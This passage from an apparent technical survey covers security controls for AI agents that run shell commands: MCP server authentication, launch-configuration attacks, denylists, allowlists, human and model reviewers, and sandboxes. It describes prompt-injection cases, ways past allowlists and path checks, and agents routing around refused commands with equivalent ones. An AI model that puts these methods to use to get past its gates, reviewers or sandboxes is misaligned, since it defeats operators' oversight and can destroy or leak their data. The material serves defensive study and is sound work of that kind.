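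Of the 7,973 servers, 3,233 (40.55%) offered their tools with no authentication. Another 2,312 (29.00%) used a fixed token or key, which works like a shared password, and 2,428 (30.45%) used OAuth. The team examined a random sample of the open servers. Most were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data, but one was a company's customer database that its operator had meant to keep internal. Anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and addresses.

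Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, went further and tested what the tools on such servers would do. Padilla, an independent researcher, ran four scans in July 2026 using eleven sources, including package registries and directories of MCP servers. The scans confirmed 640 distinct servers. Padilla audited 414 of them and found that 380 (91.8%) did not use OAuth. Across all 640 servers, Padilla counted 687 tools that advertised the ability to run shell commands and required no authentication.

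The headline figures of the two studies, 40.55% and 91.8%, measure different things. A server with a fixed key has no OAuth, but it does have authentication. Both studies contain figures for each measure, which allows a fairer comparison:

| | Zhou and colleagues | Padilla |
|---|---|---|
| Servers without OAuth | 5,545 of 7,973 (69.5%) | 380 of 414 (91.8%) |
| Servers with no authentication | 3,233 of 7,973 (40.55%) | 106 of 464 (22.8%), in one scan |

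Padilla's rate is higher on the first measure and lower on the second. Some of the difference comes from how the two studies chose their servers. Padilla left out servers that answered the first greeting with an authentication error, which removed many servers with a working login and raised the share without OAuth among the rest. Padilla also found some servers through public directories, whereas Zhou and colleagues used only the two search engines. Neither sample covers every MCP server. Padilla reports that the scanning company Censys counted about 21,000 public MCP endpoints in May 2026, and neither the two studies nor Censys could detect servers inside company networks.

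The set of servers also changes quickly. Of the 464 servers in Padilla's third scan, 193 (41.6%) were gone three days later, which suggests that many were short-lived experiments. Only 9 of the 41 servers that Padilla had rated most dangerous disappeared in the same three days. The numbers are small, but they fit Padilla's suggestion that people depend on some of these servers for real work.

The figure of 687 counts tools rather than servers, and one server can offer several. Padilla identified the tools from their names, descriptions and declared arguments and did not test what each could reach, so some may run in a disposable container with nothing of value in it. But an open shell tool on an important machine is a worse problem than any in the previous section. An attacker who finds one can send it a tool call directly, without planting text in a log or misleading a model. The model's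 training and the host's approval prompts offer no protection, because neither the model nor the host is involved. Requiring a login stops this attack by anyone without credentials.

Padilla blames the defaults more than individual developers. MCP began with local servers, and its developer tools made an open HTTP server the easiest kind to build. Padilla recommends that the standard software libraries turn OAuth on by default for HTTP servers, so that developers have to turn it off deliberately. Saltzer and Schroeder's preference for permission over exclusion supports this. A developer who forgot to configure a login would notice at once because the server would refuse everyone, whereas a server that accepts everyone appears to work correctly.

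### Flaws in the logins that exist

Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that used OAuth for login and found at least one confirmed flaw in each.

The most common flaw, found in 114 of the 119, was in open registration. The authorization server let an anonymous stranger register a client with any return address. The one-time code goes to that address after the user approves a login, so an attacker who tricks a user into approving such a client receives the code and can access the user's account. In 81 cases, the authorization server accepted logins without the random secret from step 2, or with a weak form of it. In 72 cases, the approval page did not show the user where the code would go. These attacks are harder to carry out than calling an open server because the victim must follow a link and click to approve, but the approval page may look entirely normal.

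The 119 servers are not typical of all 2,428 that used OAuth. Zhou and colleagues could only automate tests on servers with open registration, which left 1,118. They then removed duplicates and servers they could not test, including 316 behind strict corporate access controls, which may well be among the better protected. The finding that nearly all servers had the registration flaw therefore applies only to those that offer open registration and accept logins from the public. Zhou and colleagues attribute this very poor result partly to the speed of change. MCP went from no login rules to a full OAuth design in about a year, and many developers seem to have built the minimum that made a connection work.

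The July 2026 revision addresses the most common flaw by deprecating open registration. But the project's rules keep a deprecated feature for at least twelve months, and authorization servers that do not support the newer method can still offer open registration.

### Local servers and the command that starts them

None of this applies to a local server that communicates over stdio. No message crosses a network, so there is nothing to encrypt, and only the program that started the server can send it messages, so the caller is already known. MCP's security guidance recommends stdio for local servers for this reason. A local server that uses HTTP is more exposed because other programs on the machine, or a malicious web page open in the user's browser, can try to connect to it. Since November 2025 the specification has explicitly required such servers to refuse requests from the wrong website.

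The risk with a stdio server comes earlier, when the host starts it. The host needs to know which program to run, and it finds this in a configuration file. An entry for a local command service might look like this:

```json
{
  "mcpServers": {
    "disk-tools": {
      "command": "python3",
      "args": ["disk_server.py"]
    }
  }
}
```

The entry is an operating-system command, `python3 disk_server.py`, split into a program and its arguments. The host runs this command under the user's account before any tool call, and it can only find out whether the program is an MCP server by starting it. Anyone who can write to this file can therefore run a program of their choice on the machine, even if the agent has no command tool.

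OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*, published in April 2026, called this a critical flaw at the core of MCP. OX found several ways for outsiders to influence applications' launch settings. Some applications had web forms where visitors could add a server. Nine of the eleven MCP directories that OX tried accepted a harmless test entry that stood in for a malicious one. In the coding tool Windsurf, text that the agent read could change the configuration. According to bdtechtalks' *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, a developer only had to visit a web page with hidden instructions. The agent then proposed an edit to the configuration file, and Windsurf applied it and ran the new command without asking. This prompt injection caused a command to run without calling any command service, so no gate in such a service could have stopped it.

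OX reported running commands on six live commercial platforms and listed vulnerabilities in ten products, three of which their developers had already patched. It also estimated that the problem affected up to 200,000 installations. This estimate is much less certain than the other figures because it depends on how many of those installations accept launch settings from someone other than their owner.

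OX had asked Anthropic to change the official software libraries so that they would start only servers declared in advance or accept only programs on an allowlist. Anthropic declined. According to OX, it replied that the behaviour was expected, that the stdio design was a secure default, and that developers were responsible for checking what they pass to it. Bdtechtalks reports that LangChain and Microsoft took the same position on their own products. By then Anthropic no longer owned the protocol, having donated it to the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. But the Model Context Protocol project's security policy is consistent with Anthropic's reply. It notes that a client and a stdio server may run with equivalent privileges, and it classes attacks between the two as intentional behaviour, not as vulnerabilities.

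Anthropic's reply is convincing when users edit their own configuration files, since they could type the same commands into a terminal. The danger arises when an application fills in the launch settings from a web form, a directory entry or an agent's edit. The developers of those applications let the stranger's text in, so "flaw in the protocol" is too strong a description. OX still makes a good practical argument that, because so many developers have made this mistake, changing the shared libraries would protect more people than advising each developer. The allowlist OX suggests would be an imperfect remedy, since one of the ten products on its list already had one, and OX got past it through the arguments of a permitted program.

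The protocol's guidance has moved part of the way towards OX's position. A proposal within the Model Context Protocol project warned that installing a server with one click could silently run a command the user had never reviewed. The security guidance now requires clients with one-click installation to show the full command and get the user's explicit approval before running it. It also recommends running local servers in a sandbox with few privileges. The approval step helps against a bad directory entry if the user can recognise a bad command. It doesn't cover an agent that edits the configuration file directly, so file permissions must deny the agent access to that file.

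### A harmful request with valid credentials

Suppose the administrator of the slow web server has done everything right. The remote command service accepts only encrypted connections. The administrator has logged in through the company's authorization server, whose login has none of the flaws that Zhou and colleagues found. The client holds a short-lived token that is valid only for this service and has a scope for running commands.

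The agent requests the access log, and the service returns it, including the line that the stranger planted some days earlier. Encryption protects that line along with the rest of the log, so it reaches the agent exactly as the stranger wrote it. The model follows the planted instruction and requests a command that deletes the backup folder.

The service checks this request. The encryption shows that nobody read or altered the message between the client and the service, but the model wrote the harmful command before the client encrypted it. Authentication shows that the request came from the administrator's client. The token shows that the authorization server allowed this client to call the service and run commands until a certain time. The administrator did approve that, perhaps early in the morning, before anyone had mentioned deleting backups. Every check gives the correct result, so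 the service deletes the folder. Its records will attribute the deletion to the administrator's account, which is accurate but incomplete and will probably mislead whoever investigates.

The service would need information about whether the administrator wanted this command, or at least what the command would do to the machine, to refuse the request with good reason. Encryption, logins and tokens don't provide that information, and neither do stronger versions of them. A shorter token lifetime limits what a thief can do with a stolen token, but nobody stole one here, and an agent must hold a valid token while it works.

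The vocabulary of the MCP documents can hide this limit. Dissanayaka (2026), in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization*, writes that the July 2026 revision turned lessons from "confused-deputy failures" into firm requirements. MCP's security guidance uses this name for failures that occur during login. Some MCP servers connect many clients to an outside service under one shared identity. If the outside service remembers that a user once approved that identity, it may skip the approval page when an attacker's client asks for access through the same server. The remedy is for the MCP server to ask the user to approve each client separately. This does not help in the web server example, where the deputy is the agent. There, the administrator approved the right client, and the stranger influences what that client asks for afterwards.

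*MCP's Auth Hardening*, from the network security company Tigera, assesses the July changes similarly. Tigera considers all of them worth adopting, but notes that they strengthen how a client proves itself to a server. Whoever runs the service is still responsible for decisions about individual requests, rules for delegation, and audit records.

A login still keeps out the many attackers who could otherwise run commands on the service just by finding it on the internet. The remaining attackers need stolen credentials, a job at the company, or a way to influence what an authorized agent reads. Records that tie each request to an account may also deter a malicious employee, and they let the operator cut off one misused client without disconnecting the others. Channel security is therefore necessary for any command service that other machines can reach, but it does almost nothing to protect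 against planted text, misleading tool descriptions or an agent's honest mistakes.

The July 2026 specification lets a server take the command into account by working out which scopes a request needs from its arguments. A command service could accept `df -h` with a basic scope and require a further one for deleting files. The administrator would then see an approval page about deletion while investigating a slow website, which might well stop the attack the first time. But clients are supposed to keep the scopes they already have when they ask for new ones, so if the administrator had approved deletion earlier for a legitimate purpose, the stranger's command would run without a new approval request. The service would also have to work out from a command's text whether running it will delete anything.

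## 2025 to mid-2026: lists of allowed and forbidden commands, and human approval

Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the open-source OpenCode compare the text of each proposed command with lists of rules. They run some commands immediately, refuse others, and refer the rest to a person or a second language model. Chen and Lin (2026), in *One Goal, Many Commands*, call this "three-list command gating" and describe it as common practice among agents that work in a terminal.

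### Refuse, run or ask

A command that matches the denylist never runs. A command that matches the allowlist runs without a question. Everything else goes to whoever makes the final decision. In Claude Code's format, the rules for the maintenance agent might look like this:

```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "deny": ["Bash(shutdown *)"],
    "ask": ["Bash(systemctl restart *)"],
    "allow": ["Bash(df *)"]
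  }
}
```

The asterisk stands for any text. Under these rules, `df -h` runs immediately, a command to restart the web server waits for the administrator's approval, and the gate refuses `shutdown`. In Claude Code's manual mode, a command that no rule covers also waits for approval, unless it is in a built-in set of read-only commands.

A command can match several rules, and products differ in which one they apply. Anthropic's documentation says Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules. It applies the first match, so a narrow allow rule cannot make an exception to a broad deny rule. OpenAI's *Rules* describes the same outcome for Codex, which applies the strictest matching rule. Docker's *Permissions* puts allow before ask, so a command that matches both runs without a prompt. Someone who copied rules from one product to another could lose a confirmation step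 without noticing.

The gate also has to handle lines that join several shell commands. Claude Code splits such a line and runs it without a prompt only if each command could run without one. Any forbidden command blocks the whole line. Codex splits simple lines in the same way. If a line uses more complex shell features, Codex applies the rules to the whole script as one item, so a narrow allow rule will not match it.

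Claude Code enforces its rules in ordinary program code, outside the model, as Pirch and colleagues' comparison with an operating system requires. But its rules for a separate command service are much coarser. An entry in Claude Code's settings file can name an MCP tool such as `run_command`, but it can't distinguish between the tool's arguments, so it treats a disk query and a deletion alike. To treat them differently, an operator has to build a gate into the service.

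### Why denylists miss commands

A denylist is meant to block commands because of what they do, but its rules can only check how a command is written. Chen and Lin define this difference formally. A deny rule *r*(*c*, *a*) is true or false for a program *c* and its arguments *a*, and a denylist blocks a command if any of its rules is true. An operation is a change in the state of some part of the machine, such as its files. It is represented by a function *o*: *S* → *S*, where *S* is the set of possible states, and a command performs *o* if running it turns state *s* into state *o*(*s*).

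A denylist fully blocks an operation if it stops every command that performs it, and incompletely blocks the operation if it stops only some of them. Full blocking is hard because many commands can perform the same operation. For example, a user can create an empty file called `notes.txt` by running `touch`, saving a blank page from a text editor, copying an empty file, or writing a line of Python. Anyone who wanted to fully block file creation would have to think of all these programs and any installed later.

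Chen and Lin built a tool called ShellSieve to find out how much real denylists miss. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, read each program's documentation and proposed file operations that the program might perform. ShellSieve ran each proposal in a sandbox on specially marked files and kept it only if the expected change appeared. It returned failures to the model for up to five rounds of repair. This testing excluded capabilities that the model had imagined, but the model may have missed some real ones.

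Chen and Lin collected 1,709 denylists, with 13,332 rules in total, from public GitHub projects that used Claude Code, Codex or OpenCode. They examined seven file operations. Among the denylists that blocked a given operation, between 69.0% and 98.6%, depending on the operation, blocked it incompletely. Lists from popular projects did better on some operations, but the rate never fell below 44% in any popularity group. The repairs would be long:

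| Operation | Commands to add, on average, to block it fully |
|---|---|
| Read a file | 217 |
| Create a file | 98 |
| Write to a file | 97 |
| Delete a file | 54 |
| Copy a file | 39 |
| Change a file's owner or group | 11 |
| Change a file's permissions | 3 |

Closing the gaps in a list for every operation it blocks would require adding 180 commands on average and up to 603. The average is below 217, presumably because many lists don't cover reading at all.

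Denylists tended to omit obscure programs, but they also omitted versatile ones. Programs that could perform several of the seven operations got past a median of 664 denylists, compared with 281 for programs that could perform only one. Chen and Lin suggest that people who write denylists leave out versatile programs on purpose, because agents need them for ordinary work. If so, a more complete list would make the agent less useful.

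The study covers only file operations, so it does not measure how well denylists stop commands that send data over a network. It also infers each author's intentions from the rules. A developer who forbids one form of deletion may only want to catch a common mistake, and would not regard every other way of deleting a file as a failure. The percentages therefore show how rarely a denylist blocks every way of performing an operation, whether or not its author wanted it to.

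Developers of agents have the same difficulty as their users. Claude Code has a built-in list of programs that can run arbitrary code. In its automatic mode, it ignores users' allow rules for these programs and has a second model review commands that use them. Chen and Lin found that the list lacked a standard Unix program that can also run arbitrary code, and reported this to Anthropic. Anthropic had already written in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, that "any list will inevitably be incomplete". Claude Code's documentation states that a deny rule covers the form of a command that Claude usually writes and "isn't a security boundary around the program". Cursor, another coding tool, was phasing out its denylist around the time of version 1.3, in July 2025, according to a reply to positron in the thread *Executes commands without permission* on the company's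 forum.

### Allowlists and arguments

An omission from an allowlist does less harm than one from a list of forbidden commands, as Saltzer and Schroeder recognised, because the user is only asked to approve a command unnecessarily. But an allowlist that checks only a program's name, like a `sudo` rule that specifies no arguments, permits everything the program can do. Some common tools for searching files or managing source code have options that write files or start other programs, so permission to run the tool can amount to permission to run anything.

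Three disclosures show how often developers have run into such problems. In *Prompt injection to RCE in AI agents* (October 2025), the security company Trail of Bits described running its own code in three popular agents through the arguments of pre-approved programs. It named neither the products nor any fixes because disclosure was still under way. According to MITRE's *Cursor has a Terminal Tool Allowlist Bypass via Environment Variables* (2026), Cursor's agent could run certain shell built-in commands that were not on the allowlist, and Cursor fixed the flaw in version 2.3. SC Media's *Shell injection flaw found in 10 of 11 open-source AI agents* (2026) reports that the security firm Adversa AI got past the command filters of every agent it tested except Continue. Adversa AI named the flaw GuardFall, and the article mentions no fixes.

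The filters in the GuardFall tests failed because they interpreted a command's text differently from the shell that ran it. In November 2026, researchers proposed removing this mismatch by running exactly the command that the gate had checked. Trail of Bits considers lists of safe commands fundamentally flawed without a sandbox.

An allowlist is much stronger when it also checks arguments. Codex compares a rule with the program's name and the arguments that follow it, so a rule for `gh pr view`, which displays a proposed code change on GitHub, does not cover other `gh` commands. A rule can also permit only one exact command, much like an SSH key tied to a single command. However, somebody has to write many narrow rules, and users who are tired of prompts often write a few broad ones instead.

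Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands by June 2026. It adds that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% allowed anything run through a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. It is unclear whether these percentages are of all active users or only those with rules, but broad rules are common either way. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a "sizable minority" of OpenAI's internal Codex users allowed every command that began with the word `python`.

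### Human approval and the 93% figure

A command that gets past the denylist may still need a person's approval. Careful review could catch what the list misses, but the reviewer often has little information to judge the command by. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts in products show only the raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of incidents in which agents mishandled files, and counts user review as a factor in 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, including some of those 80, the prompt had not told the user enough. For example, a command that runs a script looks routine whatever the script contains.

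Chen and Lin go further and argue that people approve almost anything, so commands that need approval might as well be on the allowlist. Their main evidence is that users accept 93% of requests. This number comes from a passing mention in Anthropic's March 2026 article on auto mode, which does not give the period, the number of users or the kinds of command involved. By August the company put the rate at 97%.

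An approval rate this high means that prompts seldom stop anything. Attentive users could produce the same rate, because if one request in a thousand is harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of all requests. The share of harmful requests that people approve would be a more useful number, but it can't be calculated from the overall rate. Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they don't accept everything put in front of them.

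Anthropic's August article also describes a more direct test of attention. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for a coding study, without telling them what behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while Anthropic's automatic reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

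The decline is good evidence of approval fatigue, in which people stop reading prompts because there are so many. But testers missed about 83% even early on, so fatigue explains only part of the failure. The testers also had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, and an administrator looking after a company's web server may well read more carefully. Anthropic, which designed the comparison, also sells the automatic reviewer.

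Human review did better in a smaller study. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated agent that took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task. One group approved each action individually, a second relied on a model, and a third wrote rules beforehand for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. The group that approved each action blocked about 20 percentage points more of the excessive actions than the rule writers did and, judging from the reported differences, about 6 points more than the model.

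The rule writers mostly postponed their decisions by choosing "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and a person had approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that ran in their group. Yan's study used at most 18 prompts and described actions in plain language, which probably explains much of the difference from Anthropic's result. People seem to review better when the prompts are few and easy to understand.

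Asking for approval more often can make an agent less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who pays less attention after each request, and finds that safety is greatest when the gate sends only some of the risky actions to the reviewer. The result comes from a simulation, so administrators can't use it to find the best number of requests for a real system, but it suggests that a gate should ask only about commands where the answer matters. A long record of approvals is not a good reason to stop asking. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver, and that developers shouldn't take it as consent to the same action in future.

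### A second model as the reviewer

During 2026, the makers of the main coding agents moved much of this reviewing to models. Anthropic introduced its automatic reviewer in March and began making it the default in Claude Code on 14 August. OpenAI released one for Codex in April. According to Cursor's *Run Modes*, on 22 May the company stopped offering new users a mode in which the agent asks about every action, and a week later it recommended review by a model as the default.

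Claude Code's reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It does not receive the agent's explanations, which might sway its decision, or tool output, which might contain planted text. In the web server example, it would receive the command to delete the backup folder along with the administrator's question about a slow site, which the command service lacked, so it could detect that nobody had asked for a deletion. It would not receive the stranger's log line. A quick first check clears most actions, and the model reasons at length only about the rest.

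Such a reviewer can make two kinds of error. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) defines the miss rate as the share of unauthorized actions that the reviewer approves, and the false-block rate as the share of authorized actions that it blocks. Anthropic and Trębacz and colleagues published figures for their own reviewers:

| Test | Company | Error | Rate |
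|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' ordinary tool calls (10,000) | Anthropic | False block | 0.4% |
| Real actions beyond what the user wanted (52) | Anthropic | Miss | 17% |
| Invented attempts to send data out (1,000) | Anthropic | Miss | 5.7% |
| Real requests to act outside the sandbox | OpenAI | False block | 0.9% |
| Invented actions beyond what the user wanted | OpenAI | Miss | 9.7% |
| Invented prompt injections | OpenAI | Miss | 0.7% |

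The two companies used different tests, so the table cannot be used to rank their products. Anthropic calls its 17% miss rate "the honest number" because it comes from real mistakes by agents, but with only 52 cases, the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to tidy up a code change does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. OpenAI's 0.7% miss rate covers attacks that run remote code, steal secrets or upload data. Including destructive deletions and data tampering raises the rate to 9.8%, though OpenAI considers most of the additional cases too minor to block.

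OpenAI's reviewer approves 99.1% of the real requests it receives, a higher share than people approved in either of Anthropic's figures, yet it refuses most harmful requests in tests. Approval rates alone are therefore a poor measure of review quality.

The strongest practical argument for using a model as the reviewer is that it doesn't tire and rarely interrupts the user. In an illustration based on OpenAI's own use of Codex, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stay inside a sandbox, where they need no approval. The model reviews the remaining 720, approving 713 and refusing seven. After four of the refusals, the agent finds a safer way to continue, so a person has to answer three questions instead of 720.

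Evidence on prompt injection is harder to interpret. Anthropic commissioned the testing company Trajectory Labs to run 72 attack scenarios ten times each, using a set of browser tools. No attacks succeeded against three Claude models with automatic review, but only 0.09% succeeded on average without it, so the models themselves stopped nearly all the attacks. Review had a clearer effect with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, where it reduced the success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%.

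Both companies advise against relying on the reviewer alone. OpenAI's testers misled its reviewer into approving commands, and Trębacz and colleagues do not expect such systems to offer firm guarantees. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, which would include many commands on a company's web server. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) objects that the usual alternative to constant prompts is a reviewer that users may have little or no control over. Some products now let users write instructions for the reviewer, but a model still has to interpret them.

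### Where simple lists work well

Matching a command against a list takes very little computation and gives the same answer every time, so an administrator can test the rules before relying on them. A Codex rule can include examples of commands that it should and should not match, and Codex checks these when it loads the rule. Cursor recommends its allowlist mode to people who want predictable behaviour, and warns that its model-based reviewer can be too permissive or too strict. Lists also make reviewing easier, because a tired administrator has fewer prompts to read when an allowlist handles routine commands.

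Denylists work better against accidents than against the attacker assumed in Chen and Lin's study, who knows the whole list and controls what the agent proposes. An agent that makes a mistake has no reason to disguise the command, and will usually write it in its most common form, which a denylist is most likely to contain. A rule against `shutdown` will therefore stop many accidental shutdowns, and it takes only one line in a file.

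*Let the Agent Do It?* points out that, even without an attacker, agents that meet a refusal look for another way to finish the task and may settle on an unlisted command with the same effect as the refused one. Claude Code's automatic mode instructs the agent to find a safer method instead of working around the block, and hands the decision back to the user after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session.

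## Late 2025 to 2026: sandboxes that limit what a running command can reach

To delete a file or send data over a network, a program must make a request to the kernel, known as a system call. Chen and Lin showed that many different commands can delete a file, but on Linux nearly all of them do so through the same few system calls. A sandbox applies its checks at these system calls.

Before a command starts, the agent's program tells the operating system which folders the command may read or write and what it may reach over the network. The kernel then checks each access as it happens, whatever the command looked like. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code notes that the limit holds "even if an allowed command does more than its name suggests". Programs that the command starts inherit the same limits; OpenAI's *Sandbox*, part of the Codex documentation, gives package managers and test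 runners as examples.

For the slow web server, the administrator might let commands read the logs and write only to a scratch folder. The model may still follow the stranger's planted line, and the command gate may still let the request through, but the kernel blocks the deletion of the backup folder and the command fails. The kernel would also block the administrator's own request to delete old backups until somebody widened the limits.

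### Path checks in the MCP filesystem server

The Model Context Protocol project publishes a sample server with tools for reading and writing files. The user lists the folders the server may access. In an ordinary installation, only the server's own code enforced this list. The code compared the path in each tool call with the allowed folders and then opened the file with all the rights of the user's account.

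In July 2025 the project fixed two flaws in this check, which Elad Beber of the security company Cymulate had reported. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-53110* (2025), the server compared only the start of a path, so it also accepted other folders whose names began with the name of an allowed one. OSV's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025) describes how a symbolic link, a folder entry that points to a file or folder elsewhere, could lead the server from an allowed folder to a file outside it. OSV rates this flaw's severity at 7.3 out of 10 (high). CISA's assessment of 2 July, reproduced by GCVE, recorded no exploitation.

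As with the command filters in the GuardFall tests, one program checked a piece of text and other software then interpreted it differently. A limit inside the kernel avoids this mismatch because the kernel follows the link before checking the file it leads to. The developer of a path check can fix each flaw but has to foresee every way of writing a path.

Path handling still matters with operating-system limits, because ordinary code has to turn a user's settings into rules for the kernel. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, warns that this code must resolve links before it validates a path. Otherwise, a link in a permitted folder can still lead outside it.

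### Accounts, namespaces, filters and virtual machines

Developers build sandboxes from several operating-system features and usually combine them.

| Layer | What it limits | What the command still shares with the host |
|---|---|---|
| Separate user account | Access to other accounts' files and processes | The kernel, the network and files open to every account |
| Namespaces and containers | Which files, processes and network connections the command can see | The kernel and any host folders made available inside |
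| Landlock | Reading and writing, folder by folder, and TCP connections by port | The kernel and the host's real files |
| Seccomp | Which kinds of system call the command can make | The kernel, through every call the filter permits |
| Virtual machine | Access to everything outside a simulated computer | The hardware, the software that runs the simulation, and any shared folders |

Running commands under a separate account is the oldest of these methods, and Codex uses it on Windows. OpenAI says that macOS and Linux have good built-in tools for confining a command but that Windows lacked a suitable one. In the stronger of its two Windows modes, Codex runs commands under special accounts with few rights and adds firewall rules.

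A Linux namespace gives a process its own version of something that programs normally share, such as the file tree or the network connections. A process in a network namespace with no connections cannot reach the internet, whatever program it runs. The tool bubblewrap sets up namespaces without administrator rights. Containers add limits on memory and processor time, and a packaged set of files.

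Landlock lets a Linux process permanently give up access for itself and everything it starts. Unlike a container, it works on the machine's existing files, so nobody has to build a package first. Seccomp filters system calls by type. It can block all attempts to open network connections, but it can't distinguish two files because it can read only a file name's memory address, not the name itself. In *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis*, Willison (2025) reports that in November 2025, Codex on Linux used Landlock for files and seccomp to block the network. By July 2026, OpenAI had moved to bubblewrap with seccomp and kept Landlock as a fallback.

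All the layers in the table except the virtual machine depend on the host's kernel, so a fault in that kernel can undo several of them at once. Google's gVisor reduces the risk by handling most system calls in a separate program, though this somewhat reduces speed and compatibility. Anthropic uses gVisor on its servers when Claude runs code in the claude.ai chat service. A virtual machine isolates commands further by running its own complete kernel. An attacker who takes over that kernel still needs a second flaw, in the software that runs the virtual machine, to reach the host.

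Anthropic chose a virtual machine for Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for office work, because it could not expect Cowork's users to judge shell commands. The machine contains only the folders that the user shares with it. At first the whole agent ran inside the machine, so any failure at start-up made Cowork unusable. Anthropic then moved the agent's main loop and local MCP servers out, but the code that Claude writes still runs inside. The isolation also kept companies' security monitoring software from seeing inside the machine, so Anthropic lets administrators collect event logs afterwards, though it concedes that this is not live monitoring.

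### Why file limits need network limits

Limits on file access and network access protect each other. Without a network limit, a command that can read a secret file can send the secret to any website. Blocking the network is not enough if the command can still write anywhere, because it can change a start-up file or a program that will later run outside the sandbox with full network access.

In a test Anthropic ran in February 2026, a researcher persuaded an employee to paste a prompt into Claude Code. Among ordinary set-up steps, the prompt asked Claude to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the request came from the employee, a defence that looks for conflicts with the user's wishes would have found none. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file access and outgoing connections would have stopped the attack.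 By default, Claude Code's sandbox lets commands read credential files, so with those settings only the network limit could have stopped it.

Most agents can't simply stay offline, because they need to download software or consult documentation. Claude Code's sandbox handles this with a proxy, a program that makes connections on behalf of others:

1. The sandbox removes the command's direct route to the network.
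2. It gives the command the address of a proxy that runs outside the sandbox, in settings that many programs read automatically.
3. The command asks the proxy to connect to a named website.
4. The proxy compares the name with lists of approved and forbidden sites. It refuses a forbidden site, and a site on neither list normally needs approval.
5. For an approved name, the proxy looks up the network address. It refuses names that lead only to the user's own machine or to certain local addresses, such as the one where cloud servers can obtain credentials. Otherwise, it makes the connection.

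A program that ignores the proxy settings can't connect, so it can't get around the check. This affects most database clients and plain SSH, which users have to run outside the sandbox.

The list is vulnerable because it contains domain names, while connections go to numerical addresses. Whoever controls a domain can change the address its name leads to, possibly between the check and the connection. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a check against this in Codex's optional proxy and says it reduces but does not eliminate the risk. Anthropic's proxy does not normally read encrypted traffic and relies on the website name that the program supplies. Anthropic warns that hostile code may be able to use this to reach unlisted sites. For its own staff, OpenAI allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar domains.

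### The sandboxes in Claude Code and Codex

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* introduced Claude Code's sandbox in October 2025. The two products' current documentation describes similar boundaries with different starting points.

| | Claude Code | Codex on the user's machine |
|---|---|---|
| On by default | No | Yes |
| Where commands can write | The working folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user adds | The workspace, which includes temporary folders |
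| Network access | Through a proxy, with no sites approved at first | Off |
| Native Windows | No sandbox | OpenAI's own sandbox |
| Local MCP servers | Outside the sandbox | Under separate controls |

The last row matters most for command services. Claude Code's sandbox does not cover a command service attached as a local MCP server, even though the service may run the same commands as the built-in shell tool. Anthropic's file-reading tool is also outside the sandbox and follows permission rules instead. To cover everything, Anthropic recommends running all of Claude Code inside a container or a similar boundary.

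Both products protect certain files even in folders where commands can write. Codex makes the folders that hold the project's version history and the agent's own settings read-only. Claude Code protects a longer list, including the file that names a project's MCP servers, the kind of file at issue in OX Security's findings. An ordinary permission rule cannot lift this protection.

Other exceptions weaken the boundary. If a command fails in Claude Code's sandbox, Claude may ask to run it again outside. Depending on the settings, a person or a second model decides, and an existing allow rule can approve the retry without a prompt. Users can also list commands that always run outside. If the sandbox can't start, for example because a required tool is missing, Claude Code runs commands unsandboxed unless an administrator has chosen otherwise. Codex is safer on macOS, where it refuses to run a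 command if the system can't enforce the chosen limits. However, turning on network access in Codex gives commands unrestricted access unless the user separately configures a list of approved sites.

Programs outside the sandbox can also act before the user makes any choice. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of flaws in which Claude Code ran code too early. In the most direct case, a downloaded project contained settings that started a program before Claude Code asked whether the user trusted the folder. Claude Code now reads such settings only after the user agrees to trust the folder.

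The online version of Codex runs in containers that OpenAI manages. During set-up, it can use the network and any stored secrets to install what the project needs. Codex then removes the secrets, and the agent works offline unless the user allows internet access. This suits tasks whose dependencies are known in advance, but an offline agent cannot download a package it finds missing partway through.

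Sandboxes seem to reduce interruptions. Anthropic reports that permission prompts fell by 84% after it added a sandbox to Claude Code, though it does not say over what period or for how many users. The figure measures convenience, but reducing prompts probably improves safety too, since people refused more of the dangerous commands when they had seen fewer prompts.

Trębacz and colleagues warn that users frustrated by the remaining prompts switch to Codex's full-access mode, which removes the sandbox. They also found a settings file that pre-approved a command for starting a second copy of Codex without a sandbox or approvals. OpenAI's September 2026 documentation still describes the ordinary mode as one in which Codex can write inside the workspace and needs approval for anything beyond it.

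### Sandlock

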